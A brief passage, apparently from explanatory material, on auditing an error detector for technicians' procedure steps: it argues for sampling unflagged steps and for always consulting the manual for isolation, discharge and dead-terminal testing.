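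The people who run the detector also need to check some unflagged steps, because reviewing only the flagged ones can't reveal errors it missed. They need to check many, since at the rate in the example, a random sample of 100 unflagged steps would include an error only 36% of the time. Sampling isn't enough for isolation, discharge and testing for dead terminals. For these, the technician should read the manual every time, whatever the detector's score.
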